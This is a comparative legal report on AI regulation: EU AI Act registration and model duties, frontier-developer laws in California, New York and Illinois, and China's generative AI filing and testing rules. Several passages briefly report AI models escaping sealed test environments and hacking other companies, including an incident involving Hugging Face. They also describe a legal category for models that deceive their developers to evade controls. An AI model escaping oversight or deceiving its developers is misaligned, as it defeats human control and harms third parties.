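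Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added prohibitions on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. They apply even to a provider that never intended such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A two-person firm with an image generator therefore has to find out what users can make with it. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for a prohibited purpose.

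The operator then checks whether the system is, or is part of, a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. If the product must be assessed by an outside body, the system is high-risk when it is the product itself or a safety component of it. Under the Omnibus, software that only assists users or makes a product more efficient or convenient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that sends lifts to the busiest floors would not normally be a safety component, but one whose failure could open the doors between floors would be.

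The high-risk duties for products start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took machinery out of this scheme, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by the same date. Providers register a product-based system in the EU database only if it also has a use listed in Annex III, because Article 49 covers only those uses.

Whether or not a product is involved, the operator compares the system's purpose with the Annex III list. A system with no listed use needs no registration, but since 2 August 2026 the provider of a chatbot must still make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

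### When a listed system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm, even though it has a listed use. Officials call this test the filter, and the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) refers to the systems that pass it as "filtered". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
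- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that the annex covers

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A firm whose software converts job applications to a single layout could rely on the condition about procedural tasks. Software that ranks the applicants profiles them, so its provider cannot use the exception, even if a manager makes every final decision.

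The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write down its assessment before release and give it to a national authority on request. Under Article 80, the authority can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. The authority can use the EU database for these checks, which is the main practical reason for registering systems that their providers consider low-risk.

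### Who enters what

Article 49 requires three groups to register, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the information each group must enter. The right-hand column shows what they leave out if the system is for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

| Who registers | Main information in the entry | Left out for policing and migration |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a listed high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, data used and operating logic, market status, any outside certificate, countries, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Data and logic, certificate, declaration, instructions |
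| Provider relying on Article 6(3) | Contact details, trade name, purpose, condition relied on, market status | Condition relied on |
| Public authority using a high-risk system, or someone acting for it | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and of any data protection assessment | Both summaries |

All registrants must keep their entries up to date. A public body cannot complete its entry until the provider has registered, because the entry needs a link to the provider's page. If a council finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the database, under Article 26 it must not use the system and must tell the provider or distributor. A council would do well to check the database before it signs a contract. It does not have to register if the provider has validly relied on Article 6(3), since the duty on public deployers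 covers only high-risk systems.

Providers and public deployers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, register at national level instead. Article 49 makes no such exception for an infrastructure system that its provider considers not high-risk. Read literally, the article requires the provider to register that system in the EU database, although legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

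Entries for policing and migration go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that these registrants leave blank in the original version of the form. Officials can't see the omitted information either. An authority with access to the secure section can see that a police force uses a system, but must get the force's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights elsewhere. The secrecy depends on the area of use, so a company that sells face recognition to football stadiums for their own security would register it in the public section.

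### What the Omnibus cut and what it postponed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have abolished registration for filtered systems. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their assessments. In January 2026, member states asked whether the Commission had considered other ways to keep these systems traceable. The Commission replied that the deletion was proportionate and that strong safeguards would remain. It added that the change would remove the legal risk of companies being held accountable for failing to register an exempt system.

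EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, advised against the deletion. They warned that it would "significantly undermine accountability" and encourage providers to claim the exception in order to avoid public scrutiny. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also thought it would hinder deployers trying to check a system before using it.

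The data protection bodies seem to have the stronger argument. An authority can request a provider's assessment only if it knows that the system exists, and without a register it would often have to wait for a complaint. The Commission's version would also have saved providers little, since they would still have had to do the assessment, which is presumably the expensive part.

In the final text, Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register, explaining that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They shortened the form from nine points to seven. Providers no longer have to summarise why their system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available, though they must still name the condition they rely on. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn that a provider considers its tool "preparatory", but not why, which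 the applicant would need to know to challenge that claim. Because of a drafting error, Article 49 still requires providers of filtered police systems to complete point 9 of the form, which no longer exists.

The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once technical standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they were late. The legislators instead set fixed dates in the Omnibus of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were originally due to start.

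The database may still be missing many systems after December 2027. If a high-risk system is already on the market by then, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was sold in time. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A hiring tool that goes on sale to private companies in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database until its provider changes the design significantly. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, and the difficult question will be which updates count as significant.

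### Becoming a provider by mistake

A deployer can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. On a plain reading of Article 25, a charity with ten staff that subscribes to a general chatbot and sets it up to score job applicants has given a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, and so has become its provider. Once the rules apply, the charity will need a conformity assessment, technical documentation and an entry in the database. It would need none of these if, as a private body, it only used a finished hiring tool.

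Rebranding a high-risk system has the same effect, but the reseller can arrange by contract for the manufacturer to keep the provider's obligations. Article 25 does not mention such contracts for a change of purpose.

Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. A supplier that breaches these duties can be fined. But the charity may get none of this help, because the chatbot's terms may well rule out high-risk uses.

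The same article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The rule could be awkward for small developers. A three-person firm that builds a hiring tool on a freely downloadable model appears to need an agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the firm exists.

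### What every model provider must do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Article 53 requires each provider to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, for the authorities
- give companies that build the model into their systems the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
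- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the model rules. None of these duties involves registering an ordinary model. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on these duties only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the Commission looks at whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

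Article 53 partly exempts providers of open-source models. They need not prepare the documentation for authorities or for companies building on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that are free only for research or non-commercial use, and models whose licence restricts companies above a certain number of users. Many models that developers advertise as open do not qualify. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

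### Notifying a systemic-risk model

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

If the model has such capabilities, Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The period starts when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, so it can begin during training. A developer whose main run stayed below 10^25 must count the two weeks from the day it commits to enough reinforcement learning to cross the threshold, rather than from the end of training.

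After notifying, the provider does not have to wait for permission, but it has further duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the class can attach its reasons to the notification. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk. The best candidate would probably be a model trained so inefficiently that it performs no better on tests than models well below the threshold. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

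The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models.

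The provider of an unusually efficient model just below the compute threshold may have to notify the Commission even if the Commission has not designated the model. The condition in Article 51 is that a model has high-impact capabilities, which are presumed when its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The article does not presume that models below that threshold lack those capabilities.

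Critics consider the 10^25 threshold a poor guide to risk. The Commission must adjust it when technology makes that necessary, and can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

The procedure is least suited to models that developers never release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that this exclusion leaves dangerous models uncovered during internal testing. Its main example is the incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

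The two-week rule can apply before training ends, which weakens the objection for models a company plans to release but not for models it plans to keep private.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market. Under Article 101, the €15 million ceiling on fines applies even where it exceeds 3% of worldwide turnover. A model provider with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, not just €60,000 (3% of its turnover), although the fine must be proportionate.

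*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first use of these powers to 24 August 2026. The AI Office sent providers letters titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

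The number of companies that received one is less certain. 虎嗅网 reports more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but notes that the Commission has not published a full list. The recipients probably included providers of ordinary models, since only providers of systemic-risk models received the additional questions.

Under the Omnibus's rules for systems, a company may decline a "simple request" about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but any answer it chooses to give must be correct. For models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request as well as for a misleading answer, so a company should not assume that it can ignore a simple request about a model.

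Uuk (2026) reported in late November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So far it has only requested information, which is the mildest of its powers.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on general-purpose models. Small firms may find the last channel the most useful. According to 高, a firm can use it if a model's provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. This lets a small customer press for documents that it could hardly obtain by threatening to switch providers.

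The AI Office will not supervise most small operators. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, for example, answers to its national authority. The AI Office oversees systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses of these systems. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can enter business premises, seal records and recover the cost of an investigation from an operator that broke the rules. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

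Staffing is a concern at both EU and national level. When the European Commission proposed new tasks for the AI Office in 2025, it estimated that they would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The final law requires the office to have adequate resources, but leaves the money to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. National preparations are further behind. A European Parliament briefing found that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single contact point for supervision was, although the deadline was 2 August 2025.

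## Frontier developer laws in California, New York and Illinois

US state laws on frontier models cover far fewer companies than the EU's AI Act. California's S.B. 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's S.B. 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes S.B. 315 as the third state law of this kind. All three laws apply one test to the model and another to the company that trains it.

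### The two tests

A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, or who starts a training run intended to exceed that figure. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

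The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two figures as California and New York. Plain-text copies drop the superscript from the first figure, 10^26, so it appears as "1026", which taken literally would cover nearly every model ever trained.

Revenue from any line of business counts. A bank that trained such a model would be a large frontier developer because of its lending revenue, but a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would not. A parent company's revenue counts because the parent controls the developer, but a minority investor's doesn't. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes large only on 1 January 2028. New York gives it no grace period after that date.

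Even the smaller frontier developers are hardly small operators. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

A firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it should fall outside all three laws. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the firm itself has used very little, although the compute counted for the model includes the original training run. Illinois's definition is shorter but appears to have the same result.

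### What a smaller frontier developer owes

A company that passes the first test but not the second still has four main duties:

- publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model
- report any critical safety incident to the state, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California
- alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
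- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models

The transparency report is short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A smaller developer does not have to write about risk, and can put the report in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

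All three states define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

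The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model or loss of control over one if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several recent cases of AI agents breaking out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacking other companies. If such a break-out injured nobody and did limited damage, the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied.

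Enforcement against smaller developers is weaker still. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and the Illinois act has the same limit. A smaller company that misses the 72-hour deadline breaks the law, but neither act sets a fine. Both acts leave other laws in place, so a company that lied to customers about a model's dangers, for example, could still be liable for fraud.

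Illinois also forbids every frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires it to tell safety staff their rights. California also protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's act has no such protections.

The six-person firm with the hiring tool has no obligations under any of these laws, whatever model it builds on. It can still report a critical safety incident, because all three states must provide a reporting channel open to the public. The authorities must review reports from developers but do not have to review those from the public.

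### What revenue above $500 million adds

All three states require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework covers how the company judges risk, secures unreleased models against theft and uses outside evaluators. The company must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Because the company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to make few commitments.

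The company's transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This requirement covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's definition of a general-purpose model largely excludes. In California, the company can set a different schedule by notifying the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

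New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Registering in New York

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law requires only large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. The penalty clause refers to "any person" operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, but it applies only where the section requires a filing. A shop that uses such a model for customer service therefore does not have to file one.

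Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the disclosure statement to give every name the company does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, and three contacts for official inquiries.

It also discloses its owners. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, it lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years, including its main venture capital backers. If the parent is publicly traded, the company lists only owners of 50% or more, so it has nobody to list if there is no such shareholder. The difference may exist because securities law already makes large holdings in listed companies public.

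The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. A funding round that brings in a new 5% investor would probably count as a material change.

The Department of Financial Services also charges registered large frontier developers the full cost of administering the act, divided into "pro rata shares" without a cap. The section does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If administration cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $500,000 under equal shares. If shares depended on revenue, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold could pay much less.

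The $1,000 daily penalty for not filing also applies if a company leaves false information uncorrected. The state can impose it only after notice and a hearing, and can add any unpaid share of the costs. The daily penalty is in addition to any other penalty under the act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence can expose a company to the attorney general's penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

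The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will not show which other developers should have filed.

New York opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026 and requires companies to register by 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. In *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Chip Dispatch expects the law to cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register.

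The office in charge is the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee only in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Why this is not a licence

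Neither section 1428 nor any other section of the RAISE Act lets the state reject, suspend or withdraw a filed statement.

DIGIT has some leverage. It decides what information the statement must contain, so it could presumably treat an incomplete statement as no statement. A company that has filed but not paid its share of the costs is also operating unlawfully, and the office can adopt rules that require further reports or publications. But these powers concern information and money. DIGIT could not use the register to stop a registered company from releasing its next model, even if the office was convinced the model was dangerous.

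The original version of the act came closer to giving the state that power. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* describes a ban on releasing a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a provision for the attorney general to seek injunctions. A court could therefore have blocked a release. This would not have amounted to licensing, because developers would have assessed the risk themselves and released models without needing approval. The final act drops the ban and provides only for monetary penalties.

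*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, defends this kind of law. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker reason not to let an office act on what it learns, since a law can grant the power to halt a release without setting any technical rules.

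### The test New York gave up

Davis Polk reports that Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article.

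Under the old text, a model counted as a frontier model if it exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. The act applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

The change exempted well-funded companies with low sales from the heavier duties. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and had $50 million in sales would have been a large developer under the old text. It is now a smaller frontier developer and does not have to publish a framework or file a statement.

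The new definition does not mention distillation, so a distilled model seems to count only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The old rule had a $5 million threshold for distilled models. At the same assumed $2 an hour, that pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the rule could apply to models at less than 4% of the 10^26 threshold. A company can now train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it, without publishing a transparency report on either. A large company must still submit summaries of its risk assessments for the internal model to the state.

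Small firms gained little from the old rule's removal because it had hardly affected them. A firm that spent $6 million distilling one model would have trained a "frontier model" but fallen far short of $100 million in total spending. The rule mainly applied to the largest developers' cheaper models. Hochul's complaint about specificity does not explain the removal, and the most likely reason is that California had no such rule.

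In other respects the final act is broader. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts regardless of its cost, which will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Smaller frontier developers, which had no duties under the earlier text, now have some. The threshold for deaths or serious injuries in the definition of the worst harms fell from 100 to more than 50. However, the maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

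Revenue is easier to verify than spending on compute because outsiders can look it up in audited accounts. But revenue mostly measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, while the old test of compute spending came closer to measuring the scale of the models it had built.

### How California and Illinois differ

California has no register. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and otherwise the state depends on what companies publish. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's 72-hour limit can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In practice, a company covered in both states will have to meet New York's deadline.

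California's legislature chose the thresholds in S.B. 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It added that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also recommend any changes needed for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" companies. A laboratory with billions from investors but few sales is an obvious case to consider. Any change would need a new law, because the department can only make recommendations.

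Illinois has a register that starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The ownership rules, $1,000 daily penalty, pro rata fees and public list are also the same, but in Illinois companies renew every year and file with the state's emergency management agency.

The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. Chip Dispatch's summary wrongly suggests that they start with the rest of the act in 2027. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028.

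Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, including whether it followed its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. Companies also do not have to wait for the audit before releasing a model. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know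 too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Register of large developers | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
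| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

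### The federal challenge

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding these acts would take a court ruling or valid federal legislation. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. That complaint is weak against these three acts, whatever its merits against state AI laws in general. They differ in their deadlines and paperwork, but a company that reports incidents within 72 hours and publishes one thorough framework can largely satisfy them all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. California and New York can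 also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, and Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act if it includes independent audits. The June 2026 federal arrangement for pre-release access to models is voluntary and would hardly qualify. The order has not stopped New York, which in mid-November was still requiring large developers to register by 1 January.

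## Filing and review of AI services in China

China's rules for AI services have no compute or revenue threshold. They apply when a company offers a service to the public, and they become strict when the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A six-person firm with a public chatbot therefore faces more requirements in China than in California, while a laboratory that trains a huge model only for its own research faces fewer.

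### Reach as the trigger

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Sun and Zeng, legal researchers, describe the Measures as China's first binding regulation on generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The April 2023 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have required both for every generative product offered to the public.

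The concession is smaller than it looks because the phrase is very broad. The phrase comes from 2018 security-assessment rules, which list forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short videos, live streaming and information sharing, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

The CAC also accepts filings for services that hardly resemble a forum. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), records that seven generative services running on phones completed filing in July 2026. In November Apple completed another filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A developer is safer assuming that the trigger covers any generative service open to the public.

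In AGORA's translation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A factory whose staff draft reports with a chatbot therefore has nothing to file, and neither does a developer that serves only Hong Kong.

It is less clear whether the Measures apply to a company that sells only to other companies. They count supply through a programmable interface (API) as providing a service, but they do not define "the public". The supplier has a good argument that it is exempt if every customer uses the model for internal work, but a much weaker one if a customer builds a public chatbot on it.

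### Three procedures

Algorithm filing, the oldest procedure, is only a registration. Han Kun Law's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) traces it to rules of March 2022 on recommendation algorithms, which cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and scheduling systems as well as generated content. Rules of January 2023 on "deep synthesis", meaning the generation of text, speech, music, images or virtual people, extended the duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service. Under the 2022 rules, the provider must complete an online form within ten working days *after* the service starts. If the documents are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

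Filing a generative AI service is much more demanding. The requirement applies to providers that run their own model, and the final stage of the process is with the CAC in Beijing. Services that directly call a model already on the CAC's list can use a lighter local procedure, which the CAC also calls registration.

| Procedure | Typical user | Authority | Review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
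| Algorithm filing | A service that recommends, ranks or generates content | Provincial office or CAC | No |
| Generative AI filing | A chatbot on the provider's own or fine-tuned model | Provincial office, then CAC | Yes, including tests of the model |
| Local registration | An app that calls a filed model through an API | Local office | Lighter; the model has already passed |

A small application developer normally has to register locally. It may also have to file its algorithm, because most public chatbots and image generators are deep-synthesis services.

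If the same developer fine-tunes the model, it may have to go through the full procedure, because the authorities have not reviewed the modified model. The CAC's description of local registration covers only services that call a filed model directly. It makes no allowance for light fine-tuning, whereas the European Commission's guidelines do.

An app built on a foreign model that nobody has filed in China cannot use local registration, however small the app is. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a 2024 document that preceded the current national standard, instructed providers building on another company's foundation model to choose one that had been filed.

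### From self-assessment to the public list

The Measures do not set out the steps of a generative AI filing, so the procedure rests largely on administrative practice.

The company first tests its training data, model and safeguards, and writes up the results. It then applies through the cyberspace office of its province. The application usually includes the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and may try out the service. If satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC, which carries out the central review with other departments. After a weak result at either level, the model usually needs more training or filtering and another round of tests.

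A successful applicant receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. The provider must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product's details page. The same rule applies to registered apps.

Beijing says its average filing time has fallen to two months and credits a programme of one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed 216 filings by the end of February 2026, more than any other place, so applicants in less experienced provinces may well wait longer. The average probably leaves out the time spent preparing the tests, so a company would need to allow extra time for that.

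### What the model has to pass

The tests come from national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not compulsory in itself. But its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, and an applicant that ignored it would have little other evidence to show the reviewers.

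The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values" (eight), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), violations of other people's rights (seven), and inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information (two). The first group includes subversion of state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. The standard has no separate entry for a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, which are the main dangers addressed by the American state laws.

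| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
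| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Text, images, audio and video count as separate types of data. Before collecting from any source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must sample its content, and must not use the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider must repeat the check after collection.

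The test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870. Two other banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals.

The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300, so a provider cannot pass by making it refuse everything political. A specialised model can leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but must then refuse questions about them. A small firm with a crop-disease model could therefore have it refuse questions about history.

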